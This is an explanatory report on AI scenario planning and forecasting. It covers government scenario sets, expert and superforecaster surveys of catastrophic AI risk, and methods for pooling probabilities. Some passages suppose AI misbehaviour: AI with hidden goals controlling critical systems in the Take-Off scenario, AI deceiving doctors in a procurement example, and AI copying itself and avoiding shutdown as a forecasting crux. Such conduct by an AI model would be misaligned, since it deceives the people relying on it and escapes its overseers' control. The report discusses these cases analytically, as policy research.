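The government gives no likelihoods for the five scenarios and says that they are not mutually exclusive. The future could mix elements of several, or start as one and turn into another. An analyst therefore cannot add up the harm in each to get a total risk.

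The scenarios also leave out any response by the UK government, so that officials can add their own policy and see what it changes. This follows the advice to keep the states in a decision table independent of the options, but imperfectly, because Augmented Growth assumes that the Five Eyes countries, including the UK, have agreed on shared safety standards.

Scoring outcomes lets the government put scenarios with different causes in one table without a model that connects them. Slow Burn and Open Frontier, for example, both get a 1 for capability. In Slow Burn, AI progress slows partly because current designs reach their limits, while in Open Frontier a geopolitical conflict cuts off the supply of chips.

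But the choice of combinations still depends on beliefs about cause and effect. The government generally assumes that more capable AI will be more widely adopted, and every scenario in the table with a capability score of 3 or more has an adoption score of at least 4. The set therefore lacks the future that *AI as Normal Technology* describes, in which institutions adopt AI slowly however fast it improves. The government acknowledges that this could happen.

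Two of the 2023 scenarios scored 5 for capability. Unpredictable Advanced AI scored only 2 for use, while Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge scored 4 for safety. The update merged them into Take-Off, where AI is extremely capable, widely used and very unsafe. If a policy fails in Take-Off, officials can't tell from the scores whether the cause is AI's capability or its lack of safety.

### How the OECD and CFG sets differ

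The OECD's four scenarios deal mainly with what AI can do. Hobbs and colleagues score nine abilities from 1 to 5, where 5 is roughly human level, and estimate time horizons for mid-2030. For software, the estimates are four hours if progress stalls, two days if it slows, 24 days if it continues and more than a month if it accelerates.

Nine experts in computer science and robotics, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, were interviewed, and a larger OECD expert group reviewed the scenarios. The interviews covered what AI would and would not reliably do by 2030, how much human help it would need, and what evidence supported the experts' answers. The performance the experts expected matched the two middle scenarios, but all nine thought a wide range of outcomes plausible. Some included superintelligence by 2030 in that range, while others doubted that AI would match humans even within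 decades. The experts had little confidence that they could predict when particular capabilities would arrive.

The OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025* mentions that the trajectories paper contributed to the safety assessment in the International AI Safety Report 2026. Writers of that report had also advised Hobbs and colleagues, so any agreement between the paper and the report is weak evidence that either is right.

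CFG's *The future of AI* (July 2025) sorts its five scenarios by whether automated research makes AI progress fast and by whether one dominant actor or several competing ones develop the most advanced AI. Each scenario is a story with two possible endings.

| | UK, June 2026 | OECD, February 2026 | CFG, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What varies | Six outcomes, from capability to global cooperation | Nine AI abilities | Speed of progress and concentration of AI development |
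| Slower progress | Slow Burn, Open Frontier | Progress Stalls, Progress Slows | Plateau |
| Middle | Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy | Progress Continues | Big AI |
| Fast progress | Take-Off | Progress Accelerates | Diplomacy, Arms Race, Take-off |
| Government action | None by the UK | One possible cause of faster or slower progress | Part of the story, including treaties and state-backed races |
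| Period | To 2030, with an outlook to 2040 | To mid-2030 | Year by year, in some cases to 2032 |

Scenarios with similar names can differ widely. In the OECD's Progress Stalls, AI in 2030 is much like AI in 2025. The UK has no such scenario. Its least eventful one, Slow Burn, is closer to the OECD's Progress Slows. In Slow Burn, AI writes nearly all code and handles software tasks that would take an expert days. CFG's Plateau starts with AI reaching technical limits, but in one of its endings a huge training run produces reliable AI agents. A rival then publishes a similar model, others remove its safeguards, and a wave of automated hacking follows.

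The fast scenarios differ even more. In the OECD's Progress Accelerates, AI reaches human level on seven of the nine abilities, but the scores don't measure whether people can control it. In the UK's Take-Off, AI has hidden goals and already controls critical systems. In CFG's Take-off, AI goes on to become superintelligent, which the OECD treats only as a variant. So two officials who say they have prepared for fast progress may have prepared for quite different things.

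The three sets are also less independent than they look. Hamish Hobbs, the OECD paper's lead author, contributed to CFG's scenarios and advised on the UK update. CFG's 20 outside experts included Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of *AI 2027*. Some sentences about robots are almost identical in the UK and OECD scenarios.

One of the OECD's figures was already out of date when the paper was published in February 2026. Hobbs and colleagues used information up to October 2025 and put the software horizon in the Progress Stalls scenario at four hours in 2030. According to the UK government, the best systems had reached about 12 hours by the month of publication. Progress could still stall at a higher level, but officials who plan for the original figure are preparing for AI weaker than what already exists. A few months of data resolved some of the uncertainty here, although the UK government writes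 that collecting more data cannot resolve uncertainty of this kind.

### Stress-testing a proposal

To stress-test a policy, a team goes through the scenarios one at a time and asks what would help or hinder it, who would gain or lose, and what the team would have to change. The team then looks for changes that help in several scenarios. The UK government also recommends that officials choose a future they want and work backwards to the steps that lead there, and that they add an unexpected shock to a scenario.

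Suppose a health ministry wants to sign a five-year, fixed-price contract with one American company for AI that reads medical scans. A doctor would approve every result. The proposal is invented, but the conditions in the table come from the UK's scenarios.

| Scenario | Conditions in 2030 | Effect on the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Suppliers compete on price, and the public resists AI in healthcare | The ministry overpays for a system that hospitals use less than planned |
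| Open Frontier | Good open-weight models are cheap, but cyberattacks are frequent | The ministry overpays, and attacks interrupt the service |
| Augmented Growth | AI is safe and useful, but many workers can't do their jobs without it | The contract works well until the system goes down |
| Transformation Economy | Two American companies dominate, and people override AI less and less | The supplier can dictate terms at renewal, and the doctors' approval means little |
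| Take-Off | The US government controls access, and people approve advice they barely understand | The UK may have to wait for better systems, and doctors would miss deliberate deception |

The team could sign for two years with an option to extend, and require the company to store records in a format that other suppliers can use. These terms would let the ministry leave if prices fall, and strengthen its position if a rival supplier remains. Hospitals could practise working without the system. Doctors could also read a random sample of scans before seeing the AI's answer, which would show whether they still catch its mistakes when they approve its work. None of this would protect patients from an AI that behaves well until it has a reason not to, so the team should pass that problem to the officials responsible for AI security.

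The exercise improves the contract, but it doesn't show whether the improvements are worth their price. Suppose the flexible terms cost £4 million more and save £20 million if the ministry needs to leave early. They are worth paying for if the chance of leaving early is above 4/20, or 20 per cent. The team has to judge whether the chance is above that threshold, though it doesn't need a precise forecast. Testing a policy against thousands of simulated futures, instead of five written ones, would reveal more weaknesses but still wouldn't show whether the chance is above 20 per cent.

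### Should the scenarios have probabilities?

Critics object that readers of scenarios without probabilities will silently assign their own. The UK's Department of Health and Social Care did something similar when it adapted the 2026 scenarios. It kept Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, and dropped the two in which AI progress slows. The department took advanced AI as given because it wanted to study how the health system would use it. That is a sensible way to focus a project, but it means nobody tested the department's plans against slower AI progress.

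Scenario reports can also express probability in words. *AI National Security Scenarios*, from the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), came out of a day-long exercise that CIGI held with Canada's Privy Council Office in spring 2025. It urges governments to act immediately on the most challenging scenarios, partly because of their "increasing plausibility". This is a claim about probability, but a reader can't tell whether it means a rise from 1 to 2 per cent or from 20 to 40.

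Other readers may treat all scenarios as equally likely, which makes the result depend on how the authors divided the future into scenarios. In the UK's 2023 set, two of the five scenarios had the highest capability score. In the 2026 set only one does, because the government merged two of the old scenarios. A reader who counts scenarios would conclude that the chance of extremely capable AI had halved, even though AI advanced dramatically in those years.

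Giving the scenarios equal weights would also be wrong, because scenario writers choose them to be challenging rather than typical. In 2023 the Government Office for Science deliberately left out futures that were mostly pleasant. A research company showed the scenarios to 32 members of the public, who found the risks easier to imagine than the opportunities. The Office thought the design of the scenarios had probably contributed to this. The 2026 update added the Augmented Growth scenario partly to give a more balanced picture.

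Defenders reply that numbers would give false precision. Hobbs and colleagues declined to assign any because the evidence was too uncertain, and their experts' low confidence supports that decision. Numbers could also lead governments to neglect unlikely scenarios. If a report gave Take-Off a 5 per cent chance, a ministry might ignore it, even though a 5 per cent chance of losing control of critical systems deserves a plan. CFG considered adding likelihoods but decided against it because it wanted policymakers to take each possibility seriously.

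The defenders are right about scenarios this detailed. Each of the UK's five scenarios combines so many details that the chance of it happening exactly as described is close to zero, and the five overlap. But forecasters could still give probabilities for the UK's three categories of AI progress (slowed, continued or taken off), which come close to a partition, and leave the scenarios within each category unweighted. A department that drops some scenarios could at least record whether it thinks they are unlikely or just less relevant to its work.

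### Do scenario exercises change decisions?

There is little evidence on whether these scenarios change government decisions. The UK government reports that departments have used its scenarios widely to test policies and that they are in regular demand. This shows that officials find them useful, but not that they decide differently afterwards. The health department's case study describes how it chose its scenarios and refined them through interviews with clinicians, regulators and others, but gives no example of a plan that changed as a result.

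The 2023 exercise recommended three actions that would help in every scenario: reducing bias in AI, teaching people to use AI safely, and strengthening international cooperation. These are so general that a government might well have chosen them without any scenarios. The UK also did not follow the third consistently. It joined the United States in refusing to sign the joint declaration at the international AI summit in 2025. Many other considerations affect a decision like that, so the refusal doesn't prove that the scenarios had no influence.

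A better test would be for teams to write down their plan and their reasons for it before and after an exercise. If other teams did the same without scenarios, the government could see how much of the change came from the scenarios and how much from thinking about the plan for longer.

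## How do forecasters put probabilities on futures they disagree about?

The OECD declined to put probabilities on its scenarios because the evidence was too uncertain. By contrast, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions and how accurate they are, has since 2022 asked AI experts and superforecasters how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. Superforecasters are people with an exceptional record of predicting world events, and most earned the title by finishing in the top 2 per cent of a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. In one study, the estimates of two groups differed by a factor of more than a hundred, so the Institute devotes much of its work to finding out why.

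### The search for cruxes

The Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. According to Rose Hadshar, who wrote about it with the Institute, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts about threats to humanity and discussed them in four stages. After months of debate, the two groups still disagreed widely about the main risks.

A smaller project then looked for the cause. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, published in 2024, describes how 11 people sceptical of AI risk and 11 worried about it worked together for eight weeks in spring 2023. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, and all of the worried participants were experts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

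Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the worried group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Many participants said that something other than the arguments had changed their minds. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap.

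The participants also looked for cruxes, mostly questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their views the most. One of the strongest was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments, but such a finding would worry them. The worried group would be reassured if AI advanced for years without showing these capabilities. Yet the Institute expected one of the best cruxes to close only about 5 per cent of the gap between the median pair of participants, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points.

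The two groups mostly disagreed about what happens after 2030. Both saw about a 90 per cent chance that AI would outperform humans in nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. But the worried group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics started from how slowly the world usually changes, while the worried group started from the many large mammals that died out after humans arrived. Measurements made by 2030 are unlikely to show which starting point fits AI better.

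### How a conditional tree scores a question

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), a related project, developed a way to find informative questions. It drew on interviews with 21 experts and three superforecasters, who estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 and named events that would change their estimate. Each event is a fork in a tree, with one probability of extinction if it happens and another if it doesn't. Later forks can depend on earlier ones. The researchers turned the events into 75 precise questions and asked eight superforecasters how each answer would change their forecast.

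A question's score, called its value of information, depends on how much each answer would change a forecast and how likely that answer is. In a simplified version, suppose a forecaster puts the risk of extinction at 10 per cent. The forecaster gives some event a 10 per cent chance, and would raise the estimate to 14.5 per cent if it happened and lower it to 9.5 per cent if it didn't. The expected change is

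0.1 × 4.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.9 percentage points

The most informative question possible would reveal whether extinction will occur, which would move the estimate to 100 or to 0:

0.1 × 90 + 0.9 × 10 = 18 percentage points

The first question therefore yields 5 per cent of the maximum. A question about a far more alarming event, one that would raise the estimate to 90 per cent, yields less than 1 per cent because the event has only one chance in a thousand of happening.

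The best question in the study, on whether AI would cause deaths on a large scale and the response would be ineffective, scored 6.3 per cent of the maximum. The next best scored 3.6 per cent. It was about whether, by 2030, AI systems would seriously restrict many people's lives in some country, for example by freezing the assets of at least 1 per cent of the population for over a year. McCaslin and colleagues also scored ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites, and the best of them scored 0.3 per cent.

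The sample is small, at eight people, and the scores depend on how those people expect to react to news they haven't had yet. The superforecasters learned most from questions about concrete harm, while experts also valued questions about whether AI systems were aligned. A government that wanted to persuade both groups would therefore have to monitor both kinds of evidence.

### The expert panel and its three scenarios

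Forecasters can also estimate what the risk would be if AI reached a certain level of ability. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity about the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3 per cent a year, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems.

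The Institute now does this regularly for AI progress as a whole. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) introduces LEAP, a panel that began in June 2025 with 339 experts from computer science, economics, industry and policy. The Institute surveys them every month, along with superforecasters and members of the public. Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, also co-wrote the LEAP paper.

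LEAP uses three scenarios for AI in 2030. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, use the same approach and give these examples:

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | AI reviews literature like a capable PhD student | Automated laboratories quickly improve solar cells | AI cuts years of research to months or days |
| Software | AI can do half of the freelance jobs that take a person a day | AI can do almost all freelance jobs that take five days | AI surpasses all freelance engineers |
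| Robots | They can unload dishwashers in some homes | They wash dishes as fast as people | They can help in any home or factory |

A capability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as a person, but it doesn't need to have been adopted. Forecasters choose the scenario that fits best overall, so every future falls into exactly one of the three. The slow and rapid scenarios are therefore very broad, since slow includes futures in which AI hardly improves and rapid includes those with superintelligence.

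Karger and colleagues compared their own survey, which ran from October 2025 to February 2026, with the LEAP survey of February 2026. The table gives each group's median probabilities in per cent. Medians don't have to add up to 100.

| Group | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP: experts | 24 | 50 | 20 |
| LEAP: superforecasters | 26 | 54 | 15 |
| LEAP: public | 28 | 49 | 20 |
| Economic study: economists | 40 | 50 | 10 |
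| Economic study: AI experts | 30 | 50 | 15 |
| Economic study: superforecasters | 41 | 46 | 10 |
| Economic study: public | 30 | 45 | 19 |

The probabilities depend heavily on who is asked. The economists on LEAP gave rapid progress a 20 per cent chance, twice that given by the economists in the other study, though differences in timing may also have contributed to the gap.

In LEAP's first results, from 2025, the Institute also wrongly reported the average answer on rapid progress, 23 per cent, as a probability. The survey had asked what share of panellists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030, as the pseudonymous blogger titotal pointed out in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 20 per cent chance, and expects 90 per cent of the panel to choose it if it happens and 10 per cent to choose it if it doesn't. The expert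 should then answer 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 10 = 26 per cent. The Institute corrected its wording but defended the question, because it will be able to check the answers in 2030.

Forecasters can also give similar numbers while holding different models of progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, some panellists see data centre construction as a financial bubble, while others expect AI agents to raise companies' revenue without extra staff.

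### The panel's estimates of catastrophe

In May and June 2026, LEAP asked experts about a catastrophe caused by AI in which more than 10 per cent of humanity (over 800 million people) dies within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives their overall estimates, and the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives their estimates for slow and rapid progress.

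| AI progress up to 2030 | Risk by 2030 | Risk by 2050 | Risk by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| No assumption | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

If rapid progress has a 20 per cent chance, it contributes 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 percentage points to the risk by 2030, or about two thirds of the total of 0.3 per cent. This estimate is rough, because medians from different surveys need not be consistent with each other.

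Panellists broadly agreed that rapid progress is more dangerous because society has less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead governments to act before a catastrophe on this scale.

The probabilities depend heavily on how a catastrophe is defined. The median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or 100 billion dollars in damage. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of 272 experts, counted more than a million deaths or losses above 100 billion dollars among catastrophic outcomes. The experts gave 18 of 24 types of AI risk a chance above 10 per cent of causing such an outcome within five years if society carried on as usual. These estimates are compatible with LEAP's 0.3 per cent, because a cyberattack could easily cost 100 billion dollars without killing anyone.

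### What rapid progress would do to the economy

The economic study surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public, who took eight hours on average. Respondents forecast the US economy overall and under each scenario. The researchers checked whether the two sets of forecasts were consistent and asked respondents to revise them where they weren't.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's study *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists expected annual growth of 2.5 per cent around 2050, or 3.5 per cent if AI progress up to 2030 is rapid. AI experts expected 5.3 per cent after rapid progress. According to a summary of the study, the economists' extra percentage point would make the US economy 25 per cent larger by 2050. In the same scenario, economists expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from about 62 to 55 per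 cent, with AI responsible for roughly half of the fall, or 10 million jobs.

Karger and colleagues then measured where the spread in the forecasts came from. For growth in 2050, about 69 per cent of the spread came from each expert's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario, and another 26 per cent came from disagreement between experts about that growth. Only about 5 per cent had to do with whether progress would be rapid. So even if these experts knew how capable AI will be in 2030, they would still be very unsure about growth in 2050.

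This fits *AI as Normal Technology*, which argues that capability alone doesn't determine AI's effects. But the calculation may understate the importance of capability. The rapid scenario has no upper limit, so one expert may have imagined superintelligence and another a very good set of office tools and robots. The calculation counts that difference as disagreement about the economy. The researchers also capped growth at 10 per cent, although some experts expected much faster growth.

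### AI models as forecasters

An expert survey takes weeks, while AI models can answer the same questions whenever the news changes. Until recently, the quality of their answers was doubtful. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) introduced a regularly updated test of 1,000 forecasting questions, on which expert forecasters beat the best AI model. In July 2026 an AI model matched superforecasters on this test. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that by November, specialised AI systems equalled or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, and general models such as ChatGPT and Claude were about six months behind. Matching superforecasters makes the prediction about political forecasting in *AI as Normal Technology* look much less certain, though it doesn't refute it.

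The Forecasting Research Institute now uses AI models to forecast the risk from AI. Its *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) publishes new forecasts every week. Each model searches the web and submits probabilities with a short explanation. At its launch in September 2026, AIRO used four models (GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5) and reported the median of their forecasts, one of the simplest ways to combine them.

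The median forecast of the risk of an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10 per cent of humanity was 0.47 per cent by 2030 and 6 per cent by 2050. For 2050, Opus 5 gave 1.5 per cent and GPT-6 Astra 7.5 per cent. The models also predicted the top score on an index of AI capability six months later, then forecast the risk assuming faster progress than they expected. If the score reached a level that they gave only a one-in-four chance of exceeding, their forecast of the risk by 2030 was 1.42 times as high, which would raise the median to about 0.67 per cent.

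AIRO's estimate for 2050 is three times LEAP's, but there is no good way yet to tell which is better. The four models come from only two companies, so they may make the same mistakes. They can also find LEAP's results on the web, so any agreement with the experts would be weak confirmation. Alexander adds that AI models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Institute tested them about a year earlier. The experts Alexander spoke to thought that AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions.

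### Why a conditional forecast is not a causal estimate

AIRO's forecasts indicate how risky a world with faster AI progress would probably be, but that world may differ from today's in other ways. A minister therefore can't conclude from them that slowing AI down would reduce the risk by a known amount.

Alexander uses an American election to explain the problem. Voters may elect Democrats because the economy is already bad under a Republican president, and the economy may then stay bad for a while. Suppose the winner has no effect on the economy, which has an even chance of being bad on election day. If the economy is bad, the Democrats win with probability 0.8 and the economy stays bad with probability 0.7. If it is good, the Democrats win with probability 0.3 and the economy turns bad with probability 0.2.

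Bad economy after a Democratic win: (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) ≈ 56%

Bad economy after a Republican win: (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.7) ≈ 31%

Both conditional forecasts are correct, but anyone who voted Republican to protect the economy would have misread them.

Rivalry between AI companies could mislead the minister in the same way. It may speed up progress and lead companies to cut back on safety tests, so fast progress and disasters would tend to occur together. A law that slowed progress but left the rivalry in place might reduce the risk by less than the minister would expect from the forecasts.

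Forecasters can get closer to a causal estimate by comparing futures that differ in only one respect. In the election example, if the economy is bad on election day, the chance of a bad economy afterwards is 70 per cent whoever wins. Ten such yes-or-no background conditions give 1,024 combinations, too many for a human panel to assess but not for an AI model. It is hard to know which conditions to include. The Institute is testing how well AI models do this in a computer strategy game, where researchers can return to a saved position, change one thing and watch what happens.

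### How accurate have forecasters been?

Most forecasters have underestimated AI progress. Murphy and colleagues note that both experts and superforecasters in a 2022 survey for the Institute's tournament expected much less progress by 2025 than occurred. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Todd compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that a reader who expected what the leaders promised in six months to arrive in 6 to 18 months would have done well.

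Forecasters made some of their largest errors in mathematics. LEAP's median expert expected AI to score 75 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard problems, by 2030. AI reached 94 per cent in September 2026. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions in mathematics, in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the seven in September 2026. That summer, according to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters had put the chance of AI solving one within the year at 5 per cent.

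Some forecasts were soon out of date. In spring 2026, LEAP's experts predicted that the longest time horizon at 80 per cent success would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that METR measured 3.1 hours for an Anthropic model before the survey closed.

Forecasts of AI's effect on the wider economy have been more accurate. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on growth or employment by now.

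The comparison is a little unfair to the superforecasters, because they gave numbers for precise questions, while company leaders mostly made loose public statements that are easier to interpret generously. Todd, who made similar mistakes, explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. Forecasters who expected a return to the older trend got many questions wrong for that one reason, so a dozen errors may be little more evidence against them than one or two.

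### Does short-term accuracy say anything about catastrophe?

Waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens is an extremely slow way to judge forecasters. Suppose one gives it a 5 per cent chance by 2030 and another 0.3 per cent, and it doesn't happen. Someone who trusted both equally should now put the chance that the second has the better model at

0.997 / (0.997 + 0.95) ≈ 51%

Short-term results are more useful for judging how likely each scenario is. If AI keeps progressing faster than forecast, the probability of the rapid scenario should be set above 20 per cent. At 60 per cent, the scenario would contribute 0.6 percentage points to the risk by 2030, three times as much as at 20 per cent. But that calculation still uses LEAP's estimate of a 1 per cent risk in the rapid scenario, which can't be checked against test scores.

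The risk within a scenario depends partly on how governments, companies and the public respond, and forecasters have a weaker record of predicting those responses. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) reviews a story about 2026 that Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. Kokotajlo correctly predicted chatbots that write notes to themselves and then become agents, but wrongly expected a surge of AI propaganda and an internet split along ideological lines. *AI 2027* also predicted that China would centralise its AI laboratories by mid-2026, but several still compete.

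A mistake about timing may change an estimate of catastrophe very little, as the sceptics in the 2023 collaboration show. Most were superforecasters, the group that Todd found had underestimated AI most. But the sceptics already gave very capable AI a 90 per cent chance of arriving by 2100, so its early arrival does little to undermine their 0.12 per cent estimate of catastrophe. That estimate depends mainly on what they think such AI would do and how people would respond. Most of the collaboration's questions will have answers by 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute leaves open how much to trust a group's forecasts for 2100 if it gets those questions right.

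## Can forecasts that rest on different models be combined?

After eight weeks of discussion in 2023, sceptical and worried forecasters still differed by a factor of more than a hundred on the chance of an AI catastrophe. A government that consults both groups may need a single figure, for example to decide how much to spend on prevention. It can get one from an opinion pool, which is a formula that combines several people's probabilities into one set. Several such formulas exist, and their results differ most when the forecasters disagree most.

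### Linear and geometric pools

The linear pool is a weighted average. For each scenario s,

P(s) = w₁P₁(s) + w₂P₂(s) + … + wₙPₙ(s)

P₁ is the first forecaster's probability and w₁ is that forecaster's weight. No weight is negative, and the weights add up to 1. The geometric pool, also known as the logarithmic pool, multiplies the probabilities instead:

P(s) = c × P₁(s)^w₁ × P₂(s)^w₂ × … × Pₙ(s)^wₙ

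The constant c rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose three forecasters consider three scenarios for the next ten years, exactly one of which will occur. Ada expects AI progress to stall for lack of chips and money. Ben extrapolates past trends and expects steady gains. Cleo expects recursive self-improvement. Each forecaster gets equal weight.

| | Stall | Steady gains | Self-improvement |
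|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.01 |
| Ben | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Cleo | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Linear pool | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| Geometric pool | 0.28 | 0.57 | 0.15 |

For self-improvement, the linear pool is (0.01 + 0.20 + 0.60)/3 = 0.27. The geometric pool starts from the cube root of 0.01 × 0.20 × 0.60, which is 0.106. The corresponding cube roots are 0.191 for a stall and 0.393 for steady gains. The three add up to 0.691, so self-improvement gets 0.106/0.691 ≈ 0.15. Steady gains get the largest share because they are the only scenario that nobody considers unlikely.

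The medians, which the Forecasting Research Institute usually reports, would be 0.20, 0.35 and 0.20 here, and would also need rescaling.

### What each formula preserves

Suppose the government only wants to know whether AI will stall, so it merges the other two scenarios into one. The linear pool still gives a stall a probability of 32 per cent. The geometric pool's probability falls from 28 to 24 per cent, although no forecaster has changed their mind. This is a serious drawback of geometric pooling for AI forecasts, because organisations divide the future into different sets of scenarios.

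The geometric pool handles new evidence better than the linear pool because its result doesn't depend on whether forecasters update before or after pooling. Suppose a study produces a result that all three forecasters consider four times as likely under the self-improvement scenario as under either of the others. The linear pool then gives self-improvement a probability of 47 per cent if they update their own forecasts before pooling, and 60 per cent if they pool first and update the result. The geometric pool gives 42 per cent either way. *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) warns that when the order matters, someone can influence the group's opinion by choosing when to disclose information. An AI company could do this by holding back a test result until a panel had reported.

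*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) explains that no formula has both advantages unless it adopts one forecaster's opinion. Some statisticians don't mind, because a pooled forecast is nobody's belief and so doesn't have to behave like one.

Both formulas can also make events dependent when every forecaster considers them independent. Suppose one forecaster gives a major cyberattack and a man-made epidemic a 10 per cent chance each, and another gives them 50 per cent each. Both think the events are independent, so they put the chance of both happening at 1 per cent and 25 per cent respectively. The linear pool gives each event 30 per cent and the pair 13 per cent, whereas independence would imply 9 per cent. The higher figure makes sense if one of the forecasters has the right model and nobody knows which, because a cyberattack would then be evidence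 for the pessimist's model.

### Low estimates and the veto

If Ada lowered her estimate for self-improvement from 1 per cent to zero and moved the difference to steady gains, the linear pool's estimate for self-improvement would fall only from 27 to 26.7 per cent, but the geometric pool's would fall to zero, whatever Ben and Cleo thought. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes this as a veto. Dietrich and List's definition of the geometric pool therefore admits only forecasters who give every possibility some chance. But a very small probability has nearly the same effect as zero. If Ada said 0.01 per cent, the geometric pool would give self-improvement less than 4 per cent.

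The choice of pooling method greatly affects the combined probability of catastrophe. The two groups' final medians from 2023 were 0.12 and 20 per cent. With equal weights, the linear pool of these is 10.1 per cent and the geometric pool is 1.7 per cent. If the sceptics' median had been 0.0012 per cent, the linear pool would still be 10 per cent, but the geometric pool would fall to 0.17 per cent.

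*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) defends the geometric pool's sensitivity to low estimates on the grounds that an expert who gives one may have good reason to. If astronomers have tracked an asteroid precisely enough to rule out an impact, their near-zero estimate should outweigh the guess of someone who has not seen the measurements. The linear pool's weakness is its sensitivity to high estimates. If one member of a panel of three carelessly says 60 per cent, the pooled estimate is at least 20 per cent, however much the other two know.

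The argument for the linear pool is simplest when exactly one of two models is right and nobody knows which. *Average probabilities, not log odds* discusses a person who hears 1 per cent from one expert and 10 per cent from another, and has no idea whom to trust. If each expert is equally likely to be right, the chance of the event is 5.5 per cent. The linear pool gives this figure, while the geometric pool gives 3.2 per cent.

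Forecasts of AI catastrophe look more like this case than like the asteroid, because the sceptics start from a different point than the worried group but have no measurement that the worried group lacks. The linear pool is therefore the better choice if a government has to combine the two groups' forecasts, although nobody has shown that the groups deserve equal weight.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

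A tiny probability often comes from a calculation, and calculations can be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a risk report gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the assumption that the report's argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the overall probability is

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

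Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is one chance in a thousand that its argument has a serious flaw and, if it does, one chance in a thousand of catastrophe.

P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

The risk is now just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw, so making the original calculation more precise would hardly change the total.

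A one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw is optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1 and 1 per cent of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. In hospitals, where mistakes can kill, staff get about 1 to 2 per cent of drug doses wrong.

To estimate P(A), Ord and colleagues split an argument into its background theory, the model that applies the theory to the case, and the calculations. The chance that all three hold is

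P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, given the theory) × P(calculations correct)

With invented values of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.99, the product is about 0.85. For AI, most of the doubt is about the theory and the model. Ada may have calculated the chip supply correctly and still be wrong, because a new algorithm could allow progress with far fewer chips.

If an argument puts a risk at one in a billion, doubt about the argument will usually raise the estimate, because almost any alternative is higher. Ord and colleagues give this answer to the objection that doubt could lower the risk as easily as raise it, which they agree is true in general. The same correction lowers an estimate close to certainty and usually makes little difference to a moderate one. They answer the objection that some doubt always remains by pointing out that a second, independent argument reduces it. If each of two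 independent arguments has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, both are flawed only one time in a million.

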